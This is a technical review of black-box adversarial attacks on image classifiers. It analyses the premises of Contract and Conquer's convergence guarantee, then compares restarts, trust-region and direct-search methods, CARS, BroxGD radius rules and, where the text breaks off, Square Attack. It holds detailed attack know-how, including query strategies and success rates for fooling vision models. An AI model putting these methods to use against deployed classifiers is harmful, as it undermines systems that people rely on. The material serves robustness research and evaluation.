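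Whether to shrink therefore depends on how reliably the attacker can choose the correct half and how many trials remain. With three trials left, searching the whole range has a 27% chance of success and searching the correct half has a 49% chance, so shrinking is better if the attacker chooses correctly more than 56% of the time. That threshold rises to 73% with ten trials left and to 99% with 44, when searching the whole range would almost certainly succeed anyway.

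These figures assume random trials within the remaining region. A good surrogate does better than random sampling and may also lead to a better choice of region. But shrinking the region sharply is riskiest in the early rounds, when the attacker has the most trials left and the surrogate has been trained on the fewest labelled inputs near x.

### What restarts and varied starts recover

Restarting from the whole ball makes the excluded inputs reachable again. Suppose an attacker follows the halving sequence but restarts after every five trials. Each run succeeds 18.2% of the time, so 23 independent runs, or 115 trials, give a 99% chance of success. That is more than the 44 trials needed if every trial had a 10% chance of success, but without restarts no number of trials would reach 99%.

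Hu, Shonkwiler and Spruill (1994), in *Random Restarts in Global Optimization*, showed that drawing starting points uniformly from the search space gives the best protection against the worst case. Solis and Wets had earlier tested a method that draws starting points this way and runs a local search from each. It met their condition for global search and gave the best results of the methods they tried. On six standard problems, it needed between 135 and 273 function evaluations on average.

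Contract and Conquer restarts only after a success, so a run that has contracted around the wrong place cannot start over. The ten random starts offer some protection before that happens. If each candidate has its own search region, an input is reachable if any of the ten can still get to it. In the one-pixel example with t = 0.5, nine candidates might end at +1 while the tenth starts at −0.1 and moves to −0.5. The tenth can still move almost 0.4 farther left, which is enough to find an adversarial example. If all ten shared a region centred on +1, none of them could reach that example.

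Ten starts are less useful than ten independent runs because all ten candidates come from the same surrogate. If the surrogate's error at +1 leads every search there, all ten candidates fail. Random starts also cover very little of the ball when an image has thousands of values.

An attacker could instead restart from the whole ball after a series of failures. T's earlier answers remain valid, so the attacker can keep all the surrogate's training data and does not have to query T for the first 300 labels again. The new run would have a better surrogate than the first run and would search the full region again.

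A search can also keep distant inputs within reach without restarting. In *Progressive Global Random Search of Continuous Functions*, Devroye (1978) proposed a search that gradually concentrates on the areas around the global minima, and proved that it converges globally. More simply, an attacker could draw every tenth trial from the whole ball. In the one-pixel example, those trials alone would give a 99% chance of success after 440 trials. A real image could take far more trials, since adversarial examples may fill much less than a tenth of the ball. Solis and Wets described a similar problem with one of their own methods, which shrinks the typical size of its random changes. They wrote that resetting that size whenever it became too small could make the search global, but that convergence would generally be very slow.

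## The convergence guarantee, premise by premise

Contract and Conquer, published by Chistyakova and Pautov in March 2026, includes a lemma with a formula for the round by which the attacker finds an adversarial example if the lemma's premises hold. In slides dated 13 May 2026, they replaced the lemma with a theorem that has different premises and gives a later round for the same numerical values.

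### The lemma of March 2026

Three premises must hold in every round j:

- The white-box attack finds an input in the search region that the surrogate S_j misclassifies.
- A single number γ limits how steep the surrogates are. If two inputs in the ball around x are a distance d apart, none of S_j's scores differs between them by more than γd.
- S_j gives every training input the same label as T, with a clear margin. Half the gap between its top score and the next one is greater than ε.

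With ε = 0.1, scores of 0.62 and 0.37 meet the margin premise because half the gap between them is 0.125, but scores of 0.55 and 0.44 do not, because half the gap is 0.055.

If all this holds, the attacker has an adversarial example for T by round n − 1, for any n that satisfies

(n − 1) ln t ≤ ln ε − ln δ − ln γ.

Without the logarithms, the condition is

t^(n−1) δ ≤ ε/γ.

The left side is the region's maximum radius when the attacker looks for candidate z_n. The right side is a distance from a training input within which the surrogate's label cannot change. The deadline therefore comes when the search region is so small that the surrogate must give the same label everywhere in it. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 10, that happens at a radius of 0.01, or about two and a half times the gap between adjacent colour values.

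### How the proof works

At round n, the attack moves from z_(n−1) to z_n, a distance of at most t^(n−1) δ, which is no more than ε/γ. The surrogate's scores have slope at most γ, so none of them can change by more than ε over this move.

The attacker added z_(n−1) to the training data when round n − 1 failed. By the margin premise, the retrained surrogate S_n gives z_(n−1) the same label as T does, and its top score there exceeds every other score by more than 2ε. Between z_(n−1) and z_n, the top score can fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε, so the same class still has the highest score. S_n therefore gives z_n the label that T gave z_(n−1).

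But the white-box attack chose z_n because S_n misclassifies it. That label is therefore wrong, and T must have misclassified z_(n−1).

The proof contains a small error that doesn't affect the result. It first equates the change in all the scores with the gradient at a single point between the two candidates, multiplied by the move. This works for one score, but different scores may need different points. The proof then adds up the changes along the whole line between the candidates, which is valid and gives the same limit. The lemma also requires a differentiable surrogate, although the limit on slopes is enough. A ResNet-18 doesn't meet the stricter requirement because it has kinks where its gradient jumps.

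The argument determines T's label at z_(n−1), the previous candidate. It gives no information about T's label at z_n, because γ limits only the surrogate's slopes and T's label could differ between two very close inputs. The deadline is therefore round n − 1, not round n.

Under these premises, the attack as written can reach round n because it continues when T and the surrogate give different wrong labels. An attacker who stopped at T's first mistake would never reach that round.

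### Why the surrogate attack cannot always succeed

Now suppose T classified z_(n−1) correctly. The retrained surrogate then classifies it correctly too and, by the same calculation, classifies every input in the search region correctly. The region contains no adversarial example for the surrogate, so the white-box attack must fail.

For example, suppose the input is a single grey pixel, with x = 0.50, δ = 0.25, t = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and γ = 2. The surrogate then cannot change its label within 0.05 of a training input. The first three candidates are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, and T classifies all of them correctly. The next region has a radius of 0.03125. After retraining, the surrogate gives 0.6875 a score of 0.62 for the correct class and 0.38 for the only other class. Each score can change by at most 0.0625 within the region, so the correct class keeps at least 0.5575 and the other class gets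 at most 0.4425. No input in the region can therefore fool the surrogate.

If the slope and margin premises hold, then by round n either T has misclassified a candidate or the attack on the surrogate has failed. The lemma assumes that the attack does not fail.

Chistyakova and Pautov argue that a suitable surrogate and training method can satisfy the margin premise while the white-box attack keeps succeeding, and that both can be checked in practice. This is reasonable while the region is wider than ε/γ. In round n, however, both premises can hold only if T has already made a mistake at z_(n−1). In future work, Chistyakova and Pautov want to reduce the influence of the premise about the surrogate attack.

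The failure also lasts for the rest of the run, because the radius never grows and so every later region is also too small to contain an error by the retrained surrogate. The attacker would use the remaining queries on near-copies of a correctly classified image. The attacker can detect this without querying T, because the surrogate's output shows whether the attack on it worked. A failure in a very small region is a good reason to restart from the whole ball.

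The test for success has to allow for such failures. In the 2024 attack, Lukyanov and colleagues recorded an adversarial example whenever T and the surrogate gave a candidate the same label. If the white-box attack fails, both models may give the correct label, and that test would count an ordinary image as a success. The test in the May 2026 slides also requires the shared label to be wrong.

### One slope limit for every surrogate

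Chistyakova and Pautov justify the limit on slopes by building the surrogate from layers and activation functions with bounded gradients. This gives each trained network a finite limit, but the lemma needs a single γ that covers all the surrogates. The attacker retrains the surrogate after every failure, and the new weights can make it steeper.

The other premises make that limit hard to satisfy. In each round, the surrogate must classify the latest candidate correctly with a half-gap above ε, yet misclassify something within the current radius. Its slope must therefore exceed ε divided by the radius. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.25 and t = 0.99, the minimum slope is 0.4 in the first round, about 3 after 200 failures and about 22 after 400. If T keeps classifying correctly and the attacker keeps fooling the surrogate, the surrogates' slopes must grow without bound, so no single γ can limit them all.

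A real search has a limited number of rounds, so some finite γ always covers the surrogates it trains. The attacker learns this γ only after the search, but needs it beforehand to calculate the deadline.

Images with many pixels can also make γ large. The steepness of a score at a given input is the sum of the absolute values of its slopes over all the pixel values, and γ must be at least this large for every score at every input in the ball. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, so an average absolute slope of 0.001 gives a sum of about 151. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same average gives about 3.

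An attacker can calculate an upper bound on γ from the network's weights by multiplying the bounds for each layer, but the result is usually far too high. This extends the deadline only moderately because the formula uses the logarithm of γ. Overestimating γ by a factor of ten adds about 229 rounds when t = 0.99, but only three or four when t = 0.5.

Alternatively, the attacker could restrict the weights during training so that every surrogate stays below a chosen γ. A lower γ makes the deadline earlier, but it does not necessarily make the attack faster, because the attack on the surrogate also fails sooner if T has not yet made a mistake.

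### The margin on training inputs

The margin premise is the easiest to check. The attacker has the surrogate and all its training inputs, so after each round of training they can calculate every half-gap and use the smallest to set ε. The margin must hold on the original photographs as well as the failed candidates, so if one photograph has a half-gap of 0.02, the lemma as stated requires an ε below 0.02. But the proof uses the margin only at z_(n−1), so a weaker premise about the latest candidate would be enough.

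A larger margin does not necessarily make the deadline earlier. Longer training often pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, which increases the half-gaps but can also make the surrogate steeper. If ε and γ both double, ε/γ and the deadline stay the same.

The margin premise can also conflict with the slope limit. Suppose T gives two training inputs different labels. The surrogate must reproduce both labels with a half-gap above ε, so the difference between its scores for the two classes must change by more than 4ε from one input to the other. The slope limit allows a change of at most 2γ times the distance between the inputs, so they must be more than 2ε/γ apart. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 10, this distance is 0.02, or about five steps in colour value. If the attacker queries two inputs that are closer than this and T labels them differently, no surrogate can satisfy both premises.

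This can happen when T misclassifies a candidate but the attack continues because the surrogate gave a different wrong label. The next candidate may fall just across T's decision boundary, where T classifies it correctly. The attacker already has an adversarial example by then, so the conflict is a bigger problem for the proof than for the attack.

### What follows for a robust model

Suppose T is robust within δ, which means that it classifies every input in the ball correctly. Every candidate then fails, so the premises of the lemma cannot all hold. If the premises about slopes and margins hold, the attack on the surrogate must fail by round n.

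If the attack on the surrogate fails in a small region, T may still have adversarial examples elsewhere. In the one-pixel example, the attacker knows that T is correct at 0.50, 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.75, and the slope and margin premises guarantee that the surrogate is correct from about 0.656 to 0.719. T could still misclassify everything between 0.25 and 0.30. It could even misclassify a point within the small region, because the premises don't limit T's own slopes.

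To prove that T is robust, the attacker would need information about T itself that a series of labels doesn't provide, such as its margin at x and a limit on its slopes. Together, these would give a distance from x within which T's label cannot change.

In their slides, Chistyakova and Pautov ask how to guarantee that a black-box model is not robust, and they present the attack as a way to certify robustness evaluations for regulation. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust, whether or not the premises held, and anyone can verify the result with one query. If the attack fails, it proves nothing about the whole ball, so a regulator should not treat the failure as a pass.

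### The restatement of May 2026

The theorem in the slides compares the surrogate's scores with T's scores. Its premises again apply to every round j:

- The contracted region contains adversarial examples for both S_j and T.
- A single number γ limits the slopes of the difference S_j − T.
- At some sufficiently late candidate before z_j, every score of S_j is within E/2 of T's score.
- The white-box attack succeeds with a margin. At z_j, the surrogate's score for a wrong class c leads every other score by at least 2E.

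The attacker then finds an adversarial example that fools both models within k + 1 rounds, where

k = ⌈ln(E(1 − t)/(2γδ)) / ln t⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. The slides do not include a proof, but the formula suggests how it goes.

The moves after candidate z_k add up to less than t^k δ/(1 − t), and the formula sets k so that this bound is at most E/(2γ). Suppose the surrogate's scores are within E/2 of T's at z_k or a later candidate. The difference between the two models' scores has a slope of at most γ, so it changes by less than E/2 between that candidate and z_j. The surrogate's scores at z_j are therefore within E of T's.

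At z_j, the surrogate's score for the wrong class c is at least 2E higher than its score for any other class. T's score for c is less than E below the surrogate's, and T's score for any other class is less than E above the surrogate's. So c also has T's highest score, and T misclassifies z_j.

For example, if E = 0.1 and the surrogate gives "airliner" 0.60 and "hog" 0.40, T must give "airliner" more than 0.50 and "hog" less than 0.50.

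Unlike the March proof, this argument determines T's label at the new candidate. It also removes a circularity in the 2024 proof by Lukyanov and colleagues, which bounds the difference between the models in a similar way. They fix a tolerance, use it to train the surrogates and find a suitable round, and then require the tolerance to be less than half the surrogate's margin at that round's candidate. But choosing a smaller tolerance can change the round and the candidate, and the new margin may be smaller. Requiring a margin of at least 2E in every round avoids this problem.

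### T's scores in a label-only attack

In the slides, Chistyakova and Pautov define T as a model that returns only a class label. S_j returns a list of scores, so the difference S_j − T has no clear meaning.

Representing T's label as a list with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others contradicts the theorem's premises if the ball contains an adversarial example. T's label must then change somewhere between x and that example, which makes the list jump. The surrogate's scores change continuously, so no finite γ could limit the slopes of the difference between the list and the scores across that jump.

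The theorem makes sense if T stands for the scores the target model calculates internally. These scores exist even if the interface hides them, so the theorem could still apply to a label-only attack, but the attacker can't tell whether its premises hold. Suppose T's hidden scores at a failed candidate are 0.55 for "hog" and 0.45 for "airliner". A surrogate trained on the label "hog" might give 0.95 and 0.05. The labels agree, but each score is off by 0.40, far more than the 0.05 that the theorem allows with E = 0.1. More training on the same label would probably make the match worse.

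If T returns its scores, the attacker can train on them and check the match at every candidate. The slope limit is still a problem because it depends on how T behaves between the queried inputs.

### Adversarial examples that must still be there

The theorem assumes that each contracted region still contains an adversarial example for T. The earlier one-pixel example with t = 0.5 shows that contraction can exclude all of them after a single failed candidate. The theorem then no longer applies, however many queries are left.

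The reconstructed proof doesn't use the first premise directly. If the surrogate matches T closely enough and the white-box attack succeeds with the required margin, then z_j is an adversarial example for T. So if no adversarial example remains in the region, the other premises cannot all hold. Leaving out the first premise would shorten the theorem without making it apply to more cases.

The restatement also keeps some of the March lemma's difficulty with the surrogate attack. Suppose t = 0.99, E = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.25, and T classifies z_k correctly. The surrogate's scores are within 0.05 of T's there, so its score for a wrong class can exceed its score for the correct class by at most 0.1. At the next candidate, that lead must be at least 0.2. By then the move is at most 0.00005 long, so the surrogate's slope must be about 1,000 or more. T must be almost as steep, because the two models'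 slopes can differ by at most 10.

If the surrogate is less steep than that, T must already have misclassified z_k. Under the restated theorem, as under the lemma, the white-box attack can then succeed in the deciding round only if the attacker already has an adversarial example.

### How many rounds the formulas allow

The table uses ε = E = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.25. These values are only illustrative. The bound γ limits a different slope in each of the two formulas.

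| Contraction factor t | March 2026: n − 1 | May 2026: k | May 2026: deadline, k + 1 | Cap on the radius after k rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 321 | 848 | 849 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 59 | 60 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 0.002 |

A lower contraction factor shrinks the region faster, so both deadlines come sooner. It also makes the premises harder to satisfy, since the region may lose its last adversarial example before the deadline. A deadline of 5 rounds with t = 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the attack is 64 times as fast as with t = 0.99.

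The caps in the last column are all smaller than one step between colour values. If T accepts only ordinary image files, the next candidate must be identical to z_k. With these values, the attacker would run out of new images to submit before the theorem's deciding round.

The May deadline could be much earlier. In round k + 1, the only candidate late enough to serve as the matched point is z_k, which is one move away, so the proof needs to limit only that move, not the sum of all later moves. This removes the factor 1 − t from the formula and lowers k from 848 to 390 with t = 0.99, from 59 to 38 with t = 0.9, and from 7 to 6 with t = 0.5. The original formula is useful if the surrogate first matches T at a later candidate, because it covers every round after that match, but the attacker may have to wait longer than k + 1 rounds for the match. Chistyakova and Pautov list tighter guarantees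 as future work.

The ten random starts can delay the March deadline further. If they double the longest possible first move, they delay it by 69 rounds when t = 0.99.

Neither deadline for t = 0.99 falls within the roughly 200 candidates that the ImageNet experiments allow after the first labels. The March deadline would fall within 200 rounds only if γ were below about 3, with the same ε and δ. It would fall within 20 rounds of ten candidates only if γ were below about 0.49, even without the longer first move. The surrogate attack needs a slope above 0.4 to succeed in the first round, so the range that satisfies both conditions is very narrow.

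The slides describe the attack's 100% success rate as "guaranteed by theory". Supporting that claim would require measured values of ε and γ that put the deadline within the query limit, and evidence that the other premises held. The published results include no such measurements. The success rate is good evidence that the attack works on the tested models, but it is probably due more to how well the surrogate's errors transferred than to the guarantee.

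### Guarantees based on probability

In 2024, Lukyanov and colleagues wrote that their theorem would need significant changes to cover label-only targets. They suggested estimating the probability that a candidate transfers to T. If that probability stays above some positive number p in every round, regardless of earlier outcomes, the expected number of rounds is at most 1/p.

For example, if each round has at least a 5% chance of success, the expected wait is at most 20 rounds. Success within 20 rounds is not guaranteed, because at exactly 5% per round, all 20 rounds fail 36% of the time.

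This approach would suit an attacker who sees only labels, since each label shows whether a candidate transferred. The attacker could estimate p from earlier attacks on similar images without knowing T's scores or slopes. But p must also hold in the late rounds. Once the region no longer contains any adversarial examples, the probability is zero, however high the success rate was in earlier rounds.

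*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao et al., 2025) takes another statistical approach, for attacks that use several surrogates at once. It bounds the transferability error, a measure of how far an attack falls short when it moves to another model, and tests the theory with 54 models. It recommends using more surrogates, making them more diverse, and making them simpler if they overfit. Contract and Conquer trains one surrogate per round on a few hundred inputs, so overfitting is a real risk. An attacker could train several small surrogates on the same labels without extra queries, but this would take more computing time and would not restore adversarial examples that the contraction had excluded.

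## Radii that can grow again: trust regions and direct search

Contract and Conquer's guarantee depends on a radius that never grows. Many general-purpose methods for optimising without gradients also shrink a radius after a failure, but they enlarge it again after a success, so an early failure need not limit the rest of the search. These methods need a number that measures progress, such as T's margin, to recognise a success, so they suit targets that return scores.

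### A trust region, step by step

A trust-region method fits a simple formula to past queries and relies on it only within a certain distance of the best point so far. Ghanbari and Scheinberg (2017), in *Black-Box Optimization in Machine Learning with Trust Region Based Derivative Free Algorithm*, describe a typical version. Write f for the function to minimise, w for the best point so far and Δ for the radius. Each round has four steps:

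1. Fit a quadratic formula Q to the known values of f, leaving out points too far from w.
2. Find the point ŵ within distance Δ of w where Q is lowest.
3. Query f at ŵ and compute the ratio of actual to predicted improvement, [f(w) − f(ŵ)] / [Q(w) − Q(ŵ)].
4. If the ratio reaches an upper threshold, move to ŵ and enlarge Δ. If it is below a lower threshold, stay at w and shrink Δ.

A ratio near 1 means that the formula predicted the improvement well, and a negative ratio means that the step made things worse.

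Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by −1 to 1, in units of the budget. T's margin is 0.56 at −0.2, 0.50 at 0 and 0.44 at 0.2. The best point is 0.2, and the radius is also 0.2. The attacker doubles the radius if the ratio is at least 0.5 and halves it if the ratio is below 0.1.

The three margins lie on a straight line, so the fitted formula is 0.50 − 0.3u, where u is the change. In the region from 0 to 0.4, the formula is lowest at u = 0.4, where it predicts a margin of 0.38. T's actual margin there is 0.40, a fall of 0.04 instead of the predicted 0.06. The ratio is 0.67, so the attacker moves to u = 0.4 and doubles the radius from 0.2 to 0.4.

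The new point replaces −0.2 in the data, and the refitted formula is 0.50 − 0.35u + 0.25u². The formula is lowest at u = 0.7, where it predicts a fall of 0.0225. But T's margin at 0.7 is 0.43, a rise of 0.03, so the ratio is −1.33. The attacker stays at 0.4 and halves the radius to 0.2. The failed query still improves the formula, since its result replaces the value at 0 in the data, and the next fit is lowest near 0.47.

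Contract and Conquer also learns from failed candidates, by retraining its surrogate. But it shrinks the region after every failure, whereas Ghanbari and Scheinberg's method keeps the radius unchanged if the formula is based on too few points (at most d + 1 for d variables), because the failure may be due to an inaccurate formula rather than too large a radius. Early failures in Contract and Conquer could likewise be due to an inaccurate surrogate, since x is usually its only labelled input within the budget in the first rounds.

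### Fitting a formula to thousands of pixel values

Fitting a full quadratic in d variables takes (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 queries, which is 4,723,201 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. BOBYQA, a general-purpose solver that Michael Powell introduced in 2009, needs fewer queries because it selects, from all the quadratics that match the known values, the one whose curvature terms have changed least since the previous round. Its memory use still grows at least as fast as the square of the number of variables.

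Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, turned BOBYQA into a targeted attack by optimising 50 pixel values at a time while holding the rest fixed. They also dropped the curvature terms, leaving a linear formula that takes 51 queries to fit for 50 values. A quadratic with one curvature term per value takes 101 and did no better in their test.

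After fitting the formula, the attacker uses about five more queries to improve the 50 values. At that rate, 3,000 queries cover only about 2,700 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values, so the order matters. Ughi and colleagues started with pixels whose surroundings vary most in brightness. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack found more adversarial examples this way than by choosing pixels at random with the same number of queries.

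For the much larger ImageNet pictures, the attack works from coarse to fine. It first divides each of the three colour channels into a 4 by 4 grid and changes all the pixels in a block by the same amount. That leaves 48 values to choose, few enough for a single batch. The next grid has four times as many blocks, and the attack keeps refining the grid down to single pixels if it has enough queries left.

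The initial radius is a third of the perturbation's allowed range. Ughi and colleagues found that the search usually reached a corner of that range within five steps and then hardly moved. This is expected with a linear formula, which always has a lowest point at a corner of a box. The attack therefore makes most of its progress in a few long steps, so its results are weak evidence about how a radius should shrink or grow.

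### How BOBYQA compared in 2020

A broader comparison followed in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020). It set BOBYQA against four score-based attacks:

- GenAttack, which breeds perturbations with a genetic algorithm.
- The Frank-Wolfe attack, which estimates gradients from small differences in score.
- The parsimonious attack, which starts with every pixel value at the lower edge of its budget and switches blocks to the upper edge when that helps.
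- Square Attack, which changes random patches.

The targets were ResNet-50 networks, some trained normally and others trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. On CIFAR-10, each setting comprised 900 attacks, with 100 images each aimed at the nine wrong classes. These are some of the success rates of the three strongest attacks:

| Target | Budget δ | Queries | Square Attack | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
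|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.05 | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.1 | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

Adversarial training hurt Square Attack most on ImageNet, where Square Attack had been the best attack on the normally trained network. GenAttack was almost always last. Frank-Wolfe kept up on CIFAR-10 at very small budgets but fell behind on ImageNet, where Square Attack's success rate was 1.66 times Frank-Wolfe's against the normally trained network with δ = 0.05.

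BOBYQA did relatively better on ImageNet as the perturbation budget shrank, and at a small budget its success rate was 1.42 times Square Attack's. It also beat both rivals at small budgets when the attacker could change only the 1,000 CIFAR-10 pixels with the most varied surroundings. Ughi and colleagues attribute this to the linear formula, which is more accurate over short distances. If the budget is small enough, the formula can be trusted throughout the ball.

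The two papers' results differ on CIFAR-10, however. In the first, which used a smaller network, BOBYQA's success rate at δ = 0.02 was 1.15 times Square Attack's, and 1.59 times when the target had a defence based on distillation. In the second, Square Attack was still ahead on the normally trained ResNet-50 at δ = 0.005. Its success rate after 3,000 queries was 20%, about 1.5 times that of BOBYQA or the parsimonious attack. So BOBYQA's advantage at small budgets depends on the target.

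All these results reflect the attacks and defences of 2020. They also don't isolate the effect of the trust region, because the attacks differ in how they group pixels and choose directions as well as in how far they move. A fair test would run BOBYQA twice on the same images, once with its usual radius updates and once with a radius that can only shrink.

### Doubling and halving without a formula

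Direct search compares scores without fitting a formula to them. The attacker tries points at a distance α from the current one, along a set of directions. If a trial lowers the margin by more than a small multiple of α², the attacker moves there and doubles α. If no direction works, the attacker stays put and halves α. Three failed rounds reduce a step of 0.08 to 0.01, and three successful rounds restore it to 0.08.

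Whichever way the margin falls fastest, at least one direction in the set must point partly that way. One such set moves each pixel value up and down separately, which gives 2n directions for n values. The cosine measure, cm, describes a set's worst case as the cosine of the angle between the least favourable direction of descent and the closest member of the set. For the up-and-down set it is 1/√n, or about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image.

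For a smooth function, the number of queries needed to reach a point where the gradient's length is at most g is bounded by

constant × (number of directions) / (cm² × g²).

With the up-and-down set, the first two factors come to 2n × n = 2n², or about 19 million for a CIFAR-10 picture, not counting the constant and the required accuracy. Halving g quadruples the bound. A randomised version, which Royer developed with Lindon Roberts, searches a few random directions at a time and reduces the growth from n² to n with high probability. Royer still considers this dependence on n too strong for adversarial attacks.

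The bound works because, if the slope is not close to zero, a short enough step in a suitable direction must lower the margin. So when every direction fails at a small α, the slope must be small too. But a nearly flat point need not be an adversarial example. In the one-pixel search above, the margin seems to flatten out near 0.47, where it is still about 0.40. The bound also assumes an unrestricted search, but in an attack the best point often lies at the edge of the budget, where the margin may still be falling outwards and the gradient is not close to zero.

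One way to handle the edge is to search along it. The images at ℓ2 distance exactly δ from x form a sphere, and the attacker can try directions along its surface, then bring each trial back onto the sphere. Cavarretta, Goyens, Royer and Yger extended direct search to such smooth surfaces in 2025. Their theorem, which Royer states in his slides, gives a bound of the same form, but the slope is measured along the surface and the bound uses the worst set of directions anywhere on it. It again guarantees a nearly flat point but nothing about the label.

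Royer's slides also include a first test of low-rank attacks, which restrict the pattern of the change. In one colour channel of a 32 by 32 image, a rank-1 change is a column of 32 numbers multiplied by a row of 32, so the attacker chooses 64 numbers instead of 1,024. A rank-3 change takes 192 numbers, and a rank-32 change takes 2,048, which is more than choosing every pixel's change separately.

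The test used 75 CIFAR-10 images and allowed 30,720 evaluations, enough for ten gradient steps at 3,072 evaluations each. It compared direct search with fixed directions, two randomised versions and a method that estimates slopes. Fixed directions did well at low rank, and the randomised versions held up better as the rank rose. No method solved much more than half of the problems at any rank. A problem counted as solved when the loss reached a target value, so these shares are not success rates in the usual sense. The limit of 30,720 evaluations is also several times the few thousand queries that a practical attack can usually make.

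### Setting the step from measured curvature

Doubling and halving can take several rounds to find a good step size. Kim, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *Curvature-Aware Derivative-Free Optimization*, calculate one afresh in every round. Their method, CARS (curvature-aware random search), picks a random direction u and queries the function a short distance r to either side of the current point. Writing f₊ and f₋ for those two values and f₀ for the current one, it estimates

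slope = (f₊ − f₋) / 2r and curvature = (f₊ − 2f₀ + f₋) / r².

The proposed step is minus the slope divided by the curvature, with an adjustable constant that can shorten it. Suppose r = 0.1 and the margins at −r, 0 and r along direction u are 0.56, 0.50 and 0.46. The slope is −0.5 and the curvature is 2, so with the constant set to 1 the attacker moves 0.25 in direction u. If the curvature were 0.5 and the slope were unchanged, the function would flatten out more slowly and the step would be 1.

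A very small curvature can produce a very long step. CARS therefore queries the proposed point and keeps whichever of the four points has the lowest value, so no round can increase the value. Each round takes three new queries. A short step in one round has no effect on the length of the next, so CARS avoids the main weakness of Contract and Conquer's rule.

Kim and colleagues attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images with δ = 0.2 and up to 10,000 queries per image. They gave CARS a starting point and directions similar to Square Attack's, so the comparison between those two is the most useful.

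| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 97.09% | 717 | 1,169 |
| Square Attack | 98.21% | 1,060 | 1,297 |
| Stochastic three-point method | 53.64% | 2,193 | 3,141 |

The stochastic three-point method also compares the current point with a point on each side, but it does not measure curvature. CARS improves on this simple random search, which has a low success rate, though the search directions may account for part of the gap.

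The query counts cover only successful attacks, which favours CARS because it failed on 291 images and Square Attack on 179. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages are almost the same, at about 1,426 for CARS and 1,453 for Square Attack. CARS still has a clearly lower median, so it was faster on typical images and slightly less reliable on hard ones. The target was a small network for handwritten digits. Kim and colleagues prove convergence only for convex functions, which have no separate valleys, while the margin of a neural network can have many.

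### What growth repairs, and what it leaves

A radius that can grow lets a search recover from a short move or an unlucky failure, provided that the search starts making progress again. It doesn't help a search that has settled at a local minimum of the margin where T still classifies the pixel correctly. Suppose T misclassifies the pixel only for changes between −1 and −0.8, as in the earlier examples. The trust-region search is near 0.47, and the margin rises on both sides of that point. Every further trial fails, so the radius keeps halving and never grows.

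Ghanbari and Scheinberg accept that such methods seek only a local optimum, although they cite evidence that these methods tend to escape shallow valleys. An attacker who wants to look elsewhere has to restart from another point. A start at −0.6, for example, could succeed quickly if the margin falls steadily from there towards −0.8.

Contract and Conquer can't adopt these growth rules directly. Its target returns only labels, so all the candidates before the last look equally unsuccessful, and the first success, which would enlarge the region, also ends the search. If the target returned scores, the surrogate could replace the quadratic formula. The attacker would compare the fall in margin that the surrogate predicted at z_j with the actual fall in T's margin, and enlarge the region when the two agreed. However, this would sacrifice the deadlines of the convergence guarantee, which require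 the cap on the radius to keep falling.

### How hard to shrink

*Broximal Gradient Descent* (Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li, 2026), an optimisation study, compares halving the radius with shrinking it more gently, but does not test attacks. At each step, its method uses the known gradient to find the best point within a ball around the current one. If the predicted improvement is too small for the distance moved, the method shrinks the ball and tries again.

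Multiplying the radius by 0.9 instead of halving it made the method about 3.7 times slower on one set of problems and 3.8 times slower on another. In both sets, the solution lay on the boundary of the permitted region. On the second set, using 0.9 reduced accepted steps from 48 to 35 but raised the number of balls searched from 276 to 1,038. Shrinking a radius to an eighth takes three halvings but 20 multiplications by 0.9. On a third set, the method accepted the first ball every time, so the factor made no difference. Richtárik and colleagues conclude that their results do not support replacing halving with 0.9 everywhere.

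This is not a good reason to lower Contract and Conquer's factor from 0.99. The optimisation method sets a new starting radius at every step, so shrinking too far makes only that step short. In Contract and Conquer, every reduction carries over to all later rounds and can permanently exclude adversarial examples from the search region.

Kolzenburg and Richtárik (2026) offer a more useful idea for attacks in a follow-up, *An Adaptive Short-Step Variant of BroxGD with Linear Convergence under Quadratic Growth*. They set the next radius to the last distance moved or half the current radius, whichever is larger, so one short move can't cut the radius by more than half. The radius still can't grow, because no move is longer than the current radius. They note that Powell used the same formula in one branch of NEWUOA, an earlier solver.

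The corresponding rule for Contract and Conquer would be

ρ_j = max( t ‖z_j − z_(j−1)‖, ρ_(j−1)/2 ).

For any t of at least 0.5, the new radius is still at most t times the old one, so the cap of t^j δ and the deadlines calculated from it hold under the same premises.

The change could save many rounds. In the earlier one-pixel example with t = 0.99, the candidates were 1 and then 0.9. That short move cut the radius from 0.99 to 0.099, and reaching −0.8 took at least 19 more rounds. With the floor, the radius falls only to 0.495, and four more rounds are enough. With t = 0.8, the same short move put −0.8 permanently out of reach, but with the floor the candidates can reach it in nine more rounds.

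However, the floor also lets the next candidate land farther from the latest correction to the surrogate, where the surrogate is less reliable. Kolzenburg and Richtárik's convergence proof covers smooth convex functions with known gradients, so it doesn't establish whether the floor's benefit outweighs this drawback. An attacker could test this by running Contract and Conquer with and without the floor on the same images, without using more queries per round.

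## Shrinking the trial changes while the whole region stays open

An attack can also search more finely as it proceeds without limiting where it searches. The best-known example is Square Attack, which changes one square patch of the image at a time and uses smaller patches as queries accumulate. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it for targets that return scores.

### One random square per query

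With an ℓ∞ budget of δ, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by δ at random, then query T.
2. Pick a random square and, for each colour channel, a random sign. Set all the square's values in that channel to δ above or δ below their original levels.
3. Query T. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
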